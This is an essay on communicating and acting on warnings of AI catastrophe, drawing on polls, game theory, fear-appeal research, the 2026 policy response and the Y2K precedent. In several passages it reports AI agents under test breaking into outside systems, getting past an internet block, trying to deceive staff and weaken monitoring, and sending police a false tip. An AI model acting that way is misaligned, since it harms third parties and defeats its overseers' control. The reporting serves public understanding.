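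Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. It still counts against the hope that one good essay will change experts' minds. Those who knew the least about safety research were also the least worried, and the survey's author suggests that they may be sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the field. They could also be unfamiliar with it because they aren't worried, and so have little reason to read about safety.

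The most striking result comes from dial tests, which are the weakest method. Engagious, an American research firm, played scripts about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

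For the August groups, the firm replaced the three chief executives' statements with an account of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". What had come across as scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

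The comparison between July and August isn't a proper experiment, because the firm didn't assign people to the two scripts at random and it changed other passages too. The new script included, for instance, an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The published summary omits the number of participants and the funder. Still, the result makes sense. Listeners have to trust a chief executive to believe his warning, whereas a break-in that really happened gives them something to judge. The result also agrees with Brodeur and colleagues' finding that the content of a message matters far more than who delivers it.

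A vivid incident can persuade people of more than it proves. The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can escape a test and attack someone else's computers. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, and a listener who infers that risk directly from the break-in has skipped most of the argument. Engagious also found that participants supported the same six safety measures, such as making companies report incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Advocates of those measures may therefore not need to persuade people about extinction first.

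None of these tests recorded whether anybody acted. They also didn't check whether people understood the risk accurately, which is what Kent and Budescu were studying. A message could be the most persuasive in every test and still leave half its audience thinking the chance is 90% when the speaker meant 10%.

### The argument about "apocalyptic" language

Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI discussed the tone of warnings about AI at an event in New York on 21 September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes three of them. One, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said when asked about Coxon that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. Another, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria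 Ressa, complained that people talked as if AI would either kill everyone or hardly matter.

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair and a pioneer of modern AI, has warned of catastrophe for years, but he pointed out that anyone who shouts about the danger can be met by someone shouting just as loudly on the other side. He wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

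These were individual members' remarks, but the panel's own document of the same day also gave cause for concern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the panel's assessment of the Hugging Face incident. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It separated its findings about the incident from its discussion of what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

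The members who criticised apocalyptic language were objecting to statements that went beyond the evidence, not denying that there was anything to fear. Both sides made such statements. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the dispute, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% and that scaring people was irresponsible. His figure is clear, but nobody has evidence that could justify exactly zero, and someone who truly believed it could never change his mind, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Both Barral and Huang work for companies that profit from AI.

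The careful phrasing that scientists prefer can also mislead. When the panel published a preliminary report in July, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. This is true, but it would be equally true if the chance were one in a million or one in two. Kent wanted "possible" to be used in the same way, for a danger to which nobody can attach odds, but listeners may still take Bengio's statement as a claim about how likely the harm is.

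### A vague warning, rewritten

Coxon said that the people who build AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He may have been reporting his colleagues' views accurately, but his wording is vague about both the probability and the date. "Could" fits any probability above zero, and "the end of the decade" might mean the end of 2029 or of 2030. The Chinese report dropped the "could", so in its version AI developers believe the technology *will* cause human extinction before 2030.

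A researcher who meant to warn people about the same danger might write this instead. The estimates and the evidence from her own work are invented:

> I think there is about a 5% chance that AI will have killed most of the world's people by 31 December 2030, if the leading companies keep building more capable systems at today's pace and with today's safeguards. My range is very wide, from 1% to 15%. The figure is my own judgement and does not come from a model or from past cases. I base it on the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and on my own work, in which models often recognised that I was testing them. Most experts would probably give a lower figure. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. I would halve my estimate if researchers learned to disguise their tests and the newest models then followed instructions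 in all of them. I ask Congress to require outside testing of each new model before its developer uses it, and to fund research into tests that models can't recognise.

Readers can now disagree with specific parts of the warning. Someone who thinks the break-in showed only careless security can explain why that makes 5% too high. A senator can accept the estimate but reject the request because the tests would cost too much or do too little good. The estimate is conditional on today's pace and safeguards because the warning is meant to make people improve the safeguards. If they do, a safe 2030 would not count against the warning.

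The new version also shows why the number is needed. In Kent's table, a 5% chance counts as "almost certainly not". A researcher who saw a 5% chance of AI killing most people by 2030 and followed the table would have to write that this will almost certainly not happen. Her statement would be accurate, but readers would ignore the risk.

The rewritten warning is about ten times as long as Coxon's sentence and much less likely to reach 100 million people. Newspapers will cut it, probably from the bottom. The researcher should therefore put the event, date, probability and condition in her first sentence, so that someone who reads only that sentence still knows how likely she thinks the event is.

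## Why people who believe a warning may still not act

People who understand and believe a warning may still do nothing, though by then the forecaster has done most of what she can. They may lose more from precautions than they gain, or be afraid to act before their competitors do. Some can't think of anything that would help, some care more about other problems, and some have the power to act but no specific proposal to consider. In the autumn of 2026, all of these reasons affected how Americans responded to warnings about AI.

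### Who pays for a precaution

The shepherd's neighbours could believe his 5% forecast and reasonably stay in bed because they had less to lose than he did. Politicians face a similar problem when the expense comes years before the benefit. If a mayor raises taxes to build a flood wall, voters notice the bill this year, but the people whose homes it keeps dry in ten years probably won't thank her.

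*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage by an estimate in the paper. A president who cares mainly about the next election therefore has a reason to delay spending until after a disaster, even if they believe the warning.

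A company that delays an AI model loses money straight away, while the benefit goes to everyone the model might have harmed. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, shows both sides of this conflict. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that proposed laws could force it to shut down its most powerful systems. An investor who believed the warning about catastrophic risks had little reason not to buy shares, because somebody else would have bought them and the danger would have been much the same.

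### Waiting for competitors

Jacob Coxon, quoted in an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, blamed competition between companies and countries for keeping even worried developers at work.

Suppose that two companies can each race or slow down. The figures below are invented, and show what one of them gains or loses in billions of dollars, including its share of any harm:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
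|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 | −5 |
| Company races | 9 | 2 |

The company is better off racing whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Solving it takes somebody who can penalise a company for racing, because each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down.

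The outlook is better if a company that races alone would make only 5, perhaps because customers would desert it. Slowing down then pays as long as the rival does so too. If q is the probability that the rival slows down, the company should slow down when

6q − 5(1 − q) > 5q + 2(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 7/8, or 87.5%. A company that is only 80% sure of its rival should still race. It is harder to be sure of several rivals at once. If each of four rivals is 95% likely to slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that all four will is 81%.

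Outside inspectors can help when each company is willing to slow down if the others do, because each can then find out whether the others really have. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by not slowing down whatever the others do, inspectors achieve little unless somebody punishes the companies they catch cheating.

Companies that slow down together also risk being sued. Four paying chatbot users have filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of breaking competition law by coordinating a slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They filed it within about a week of the companies' first statements on the subject.

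Governments compete too. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of public policy, told a conference in Singapore that if countries' rules differ widely, companies may move to wherever the rules suit them best, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Google would benefit if governments took this as a reason for lighter rules, but ministers do worry about companies leaving.

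### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, published a model of what people do when a message frightens them. Suppose a woman reads that radon, a radioactive gas, may be leaking into her cellar. She considers how bad that would be and how likely it is. If the danger seems small, she forgets about it. If it seems large, her next step depends on what Witte called efficacy, which is whether the recommended action works and whether she can take it.

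A homeowner warned about radon will probably order a test if a cheap test and a fan would solve the problem. If she believes that fans are useless, or can't afford one, she is more likely to try to reduce her fear than the radon. She may avoid thinking about the cellar or decide that the scientists are exaggerating. Witte called the practical response "danger control" and the emotional one "fear control". Witte's model implies that a very frightening warning with no remedy can backfire.

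Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested such ideas in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of those who did not. The shift was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not.

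Witte was therefore right that including a remedy makes a warning more persuasive. But messages without one still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Frightening messages also worked better for one-time actions, such as having a medical test, than for lasting changes of habit.

Many of these studies concerned things people can do for themselves, such as giving up smoking. Most people who fear AI have no such option. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he thinks of the film *Terminator* when he considers where AI may lead. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

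In November 2026 voters acted on one part of AI. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Someone who doesn't want a data centre in town can vote against it and then see whether it gets built. It would be much harder to write a local measure that stopped a company in another state from training a dangerous model. People also had ordinary reasons to object to data centres. In a March poll, they mainly mentioned electricity costs, water and noise, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026).

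### Many worries, in order

A danger can worry most voters and still come well below their other concerns. In October, pollsters working for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about several possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible consequence | Share who saw a high risk |
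|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

People may rank extinction last because they think it is less likely, not because they care less about it. The ranking also depends on how the question is worded. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

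Congress moved faster on electricity costs than on human control of AI. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a fairly weak one on the power costs of data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would, among other things, protect households from those costs. It is sensible for senators to spend time on this, because their constituents receive an electricity bill every month and can tell whether it has gone up.

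An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI is therefore no longer a minor issue, but the question combined AI with data centres, so nobody can tell how many of these voters were thinking of extinction.

### Giving someone a decision to make

Research on preventing wars deals with the same gap between warning and action. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats the step from warning to preventive policy as a problem of persuasion. On that view, writing an accurate report is only part of an analyst's job. She also needs to know who can make the decision, when they will make it and what they could do, and she has to compete with others for their attention.

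The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing because they wanted to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, the warnings reached people with authority, unlike the Challenger engineers' objection.

An executive may worry when an employee says "our oversight of tests is weak", but the warning doesn't give her a specific decision to make. The employee could instead say "postpone Thursday's test until Monday, so that an engineer can watch what the agents send over the network". She may still refuse, but then everyone knows what she refused. The alert scale at Pinatubo helped link warnings to decisions in advance.

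Members of Congress, by contrast, have too many options. An Associated Press report of 4 December, published by WPXI as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, lists safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the leading proposals. Legislators had not agreed on which of these to adopt, who should write a federal law, or whether it should override state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

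### The warnings of 2026

Warnings about AI and disclosures of actual incidents came at nearly the same time in 2026, which makes it difficult to tell which of them people were responding to:

| Date | Warnings | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| July | A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appears | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns, and colleagues at Anthropic back him | Anthropic discloses a fourth case in which Claude reached outside systems during a test |
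| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | |
| 23 September | Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI brief the UN Security Council | |
| 25 September | | News breaks that OpenAI's agents got into US government websites |
| October | Anthropic warns investors of existential risk | OpenAI reports that its agents tried to deceive staff and weaken monitoring; Anthropic reports that its agents sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip |

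Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that senior employees at AI companies were generally more worried about extinction than junior ones. This is one insider's impression, but it suggests that fear is not limited to junior staff.

Amodei's essay was more specific than most of the other warnings. He wrote that encouraging companies to compete on safety was no longer enough and they had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to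 admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

The Associated Press reported that Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone. Few warnings have had such a powerful audience, but the Council's members include the United States and China, and each has reason to fear that the other won't slow down.

### What Americans believed

Most Americans took the danger seriously, although pollsters described it in different ways. The surveys include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and a survey by the firm Public First for Politico, which appears in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The questions are paraphrased:

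| Poll | Adults | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | National sample | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
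| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | How great is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% "high risk" |

The answers range from 33% to 73% partly because being concerned about a danger is different from thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be very concerned about it without calling it a high risk. The polls therefore show that most Americans think the danger is worth worrying about, but not that most expect it to happen.

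The polls also can't show how much of this worry came from the September warnings. In May 2023, 54% of Americans said that AI would threaten humanity rather than help it, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), but the wording was different, so the two years are not comparable. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm in March 2026 and 53% in September. Two months of alarming news had made no visible difference to that answer, although people can fear for humanity and still expect AI to be useful at work.

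Even more people supported precautions than worried about extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 47% said American companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about half of those in the Politico poll thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and only 26% thought they were marketing their products. Apparently, then, many people accept the warnings as sincere without trusting the people who give them. Public disbelief cannot be the main reason Congress passed no safety law that autumn.

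### How governments and companies responded

President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 19 September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. Ten days later, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee review the findings.

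In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton said would assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027). The Force has also called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, such as keeping monitoring systems where agents can't reach them. The Federal Trade Commission went further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents and safeguards.

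Congress postponed action on AI safety. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut". Republican senators later blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the House went home to campaign although more than 100 Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel the recess.

State governments did more. In early September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the AI laws of Illinois, California and three other states will remain the minimum that companies must meet. Virginia's governor ordered a plan for AI-related cyberattacks, with at least quarterly briefings and a yearly practice exercise, according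 to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Later that month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI.

Some AI companies slowed down on their own. OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. On 25 September it paused training its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer.

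By early December 2026 the main requests stood as follows:

| Request | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators into the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded access; Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay without promising it | Partly acted on |
| Slow the pace of development | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, but no agreement binds the industry | Partly acted on |
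| Pass binding federal safety rules | The Senate blocked two bills, and legislators are preparing others for 2027 | Deferred |
| Ban superintelligence | Trump opposes slowing down; Bernie Sanders's bill remains a proposal | Rejected by the White House |
| Certify independent evaluators | California passed two laws | Acted on in one state |
| Cooperate internationally | Governments issued a joint call and agreed to talks | Partly acted on |

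The warnings probably did not cause all of this. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, so it had passed both bills before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his essay. Anthropic announced its pauses the same day the session ended. OpenAI's September pause came within hours of the news about government websites. The Press Trust of India reported that the company attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. A company whose agents are attacking other people's computers has a good legal reason to stop, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

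The evaluators are the best evidence that a warning worked. Altman matched Amodei's commitment on the day the essay appeared, two months after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei had proposed a specific step that was much less demanding than a pause, and had already promised to take it himself. But the attack may have been why Altman was willing to listen.

The accord is harder to explain. It came five weeks before an election, after the warnings, the incidents, bad polls and calls for tougher laws. Trump may have wanted to reassure voters without restricting the companies, and the companies may have wanted to avoid stricter rules.

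### After the elections

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

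Members of Congress can investigate without the president's agreement. Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the most prominent bipartisan safety bill, to require more incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes.

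Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states were passing laws. The group Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt development of the most advanced AI.

Even new laws might not let governments act on warnings of unlikely disasters. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the government could ask a court to block a model only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. A researcher who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe within four years would struggle to show that the risk was imminent. AI safety advocates criticised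 the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

### Reasons for saying no

Trump's best-known reason for refusing to slow AI development is competition with China. If American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, the United States might lose its lead without making anybody safer. Altman has replied that competitive pressure shouldn't justify recklessness, and fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China highly important. Neither point refutes the argument, because a pause that only moves dangerous work to another country is a poor precaution, however popular it is. The argument is weakest against measures that cause little delay, such as reporting incidents.

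Slowing down also means giving up benefits. Trump regards AI as important for the American stock market, and millions of people have pensions invested there. AI may also speed up medical research. Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still, on average, save more lives than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000.

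That calculation favours a pause only if the pause makes extinction less likely. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of letting a more careless developer take the lead, and that developer would raise the risk of extinction by five percentage points. The pause then adds half a percentage point of risk (0.1 × 5), so it is worthwhile only if it reduces risk by more than that in other ways. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about what China or a rival company would do.

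The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Singapore in May that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make the public demand an end to AI and waste the trillions of dollars invested in it. If he is right, people who care mainly about AI's benefits should also want precautions. But his argument does not show that any particular precaution would prevent such a disaster.

Other decision-makers doubt the evidence. A senator may see the Hugging Face attack as a reason for better computer security, not for a halt to AI. She may also think people are the greater danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. These are reasonable grounds for refusing a ban but poor grounds for refusing to make companies report incidents, because she would need those reports to find out whether her doubts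 are justified.

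## Warnings that alter the outcome they predict

In the Bible, Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They believe him and repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, treats this as the classic self-negating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people act on it.

When people ignore a warning, the forecaster learns something about its accuracy from whether the harm happens. If they act on it and nothing happens, she may be unable to tell whether she prevented a disaster or frightened people for no reason.

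### Bank runs and empty pharmacies

The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors believe it and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the collapse as proof. In a footnote, Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. Neither happens in astronomy, where predicting the path of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

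The same warning can prevent the harm it predicts or cause it. In the late 1990s people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000 and interrupt the supply of medicines. One British medical practice began giving its most vulnerable patients enough for 90 days instead of 30. This protected those patients, but as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) pointed out in *The Millennium Bug*, supplies would quickly have run out if every practice had done it. Patients could then have gone without insulin even if every computer had worked.

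### Whether a published forecast can stay correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because a sufficiently authoritative forecast would change people's behavior and therefore the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a modern example in which a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

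Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that the problem sometimes has a solution, as Herbert Simon did separately in the same year. The forecaster has to allow for the response before she publishes. Say that a town has a 30% chance of running short of water in August if nobody hears a forecast. People who hear one use less water, and each percentage point she publishes lowers the true chance by half a point:

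| Published chance | True chance after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |

If she publishes 30%, which was correct while she kept it to herself, it becomes wrong. If she publishes 20%, it stays correct.

A forecast that stays correct after people respond to it always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published chance never causes a sudden jump in the true chance. On a square graph with the published chance along the bottom and the true chance up the side, both from 0% to 100%, the forecast is correct where the two are equal, along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch that diagonal somewhere.

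Governments often respond in jumps, because a law either passes or doesn't. Suppose an AI disaster has a 20% chance of happening without a certain safeguard and a 4% chance with it, and the government will adopt the safeguard if the published chance is 10% or more. Publishing any figure of 10% or more then makes the true chance 4%, while publishing a lower one leaves it at 20%, so no figure the forecaster publishes can be correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some authors think social responses are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies.

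*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can get around the jumps if she has many similar events to learn from and may choose her forecasts partly at random. In the example, she could publish 9.9% three times out of eight and 10% the other five times. Disaster would follow 20% of the first group and 4% of the second, or 10% overall, which matches what she published. This could work for thousands of hospital patients. It would not work for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because nobody has seen how governments respond to such a forecast and the forecaster could not adjust it afterwards.

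Perdomo also warns that an accurate forecast may not be desirable. In the town, publishing 20% is accurate and leaves a 20% risk of shortage. Publishing 60% would be badly wrong, because it would scare people into saving so much water that the risk disappeared.

### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers would take "00" to mean 1900. This became known as the Y2K problem. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record showed that she was born in "88". People feared that thousands of systems would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999, leaving them without electricity, water or bank accounts.

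Some Y2K warnings were careful. In July 1998 Anderson told his university that he saw about a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than two days, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries.

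The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Y2K work, puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for this is poor.

Very little happened when the date changed to 2000, and the power stayed on. A New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years. Some failures were worse. A computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

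*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on Y2K repairs had been necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had said beforehand that the danger was overstated, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Both could cite the uneventful New Year's night as evidence.

### What happened where people did little

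Countries that hardly prepared offer a better test than countries that did. The probabilities below are invented. They show how far someone who began with a 50% belief that the threat was exaggerated should move after each observation:

| Observation | Its chance if the threat was serious | Its chance if the threat was exaggerated | New belief that it was exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster in a country that made repairs | 90% | 99% | 52% |
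| No disaster in a country that did little | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| The same, if other countries' repairs protected it | 70% | 95% | 58% |

Quiggin relies on countries that did little about Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe ignored it. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but little went wrong in either country. Schools and small businesses that had done no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

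People who defend the repairs reply that the unprepared benefited from everyone else's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide. Thomas adds that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of business code in 1996 but eventually fell to a few cents, so late starters could catch up cheaply. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work other countries did in the last two months of 1999.

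Quiggin finds the argument about dependence on computers absurd for a country like Italy, which had them everywhere. He also asks why Australia didn't wait for others to write the patches, if that worked so well.

Italy also did more to prepare for Y2K than is commonly believed. Thomas cites an estimate that in 1999 it spent $97 on Y2K per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computers, compared with $195 in the United States. The real gap was probably wider, because the United States had started earlier and spent only about a third of its total in 1999.

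Evidence from before the deadline is more useful because people interpreted it without knowing the outcome. Some of it shows that the bug was real. In 1998, when a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Other tests suggested that serious faults were uncommon. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. By late 1999, tests had lowered the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%.

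Anderson published his own evidence three weeks before the deadline. Cambridge University had checked systems in over 150 departments, institutes and colleges. It had fixed or replaced some, but none of the bugs it found would have done serious harm if ignored until January. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had helped persuade Anderson to buy a secluded house with a well. By December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it, though he still worried about large banks.

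The Y2K repairs to essential systems were probably worthwhile and much of the rest was not. Quiggin agrees that engineers had to fix systems such as GPS, but objects to the money organisations spent checking things like microwave ovens. This judgement rests on scattered evidence. Australia spent about A$12 billion, and its 17-page report on the spending did not try to compare costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin says that hardly anyone on either side has changed their mind.

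### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecaster can avoid part of this confusion by making a conditional forecast, one that states what she assumes about people's response. For instance, she could publish this in January 2027:

> The chance that AI agents black out a whole American state for two days by the end of 2030 is 20% if Congress has not required outside testing of new models by the end of 2027, and 4% if it has.

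This solves the problem of the government that responds in jumps, because both figures can be right whatever Congress does. The forecaster no longer has to predict how Congress will react to her forecast.

Only one of the figures will ever face a test, though. The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, works as usual for the condition that comes about:

| | Score if there is a blackout | Score if there is none | Figure that stays untested |
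|---|---|---|---|
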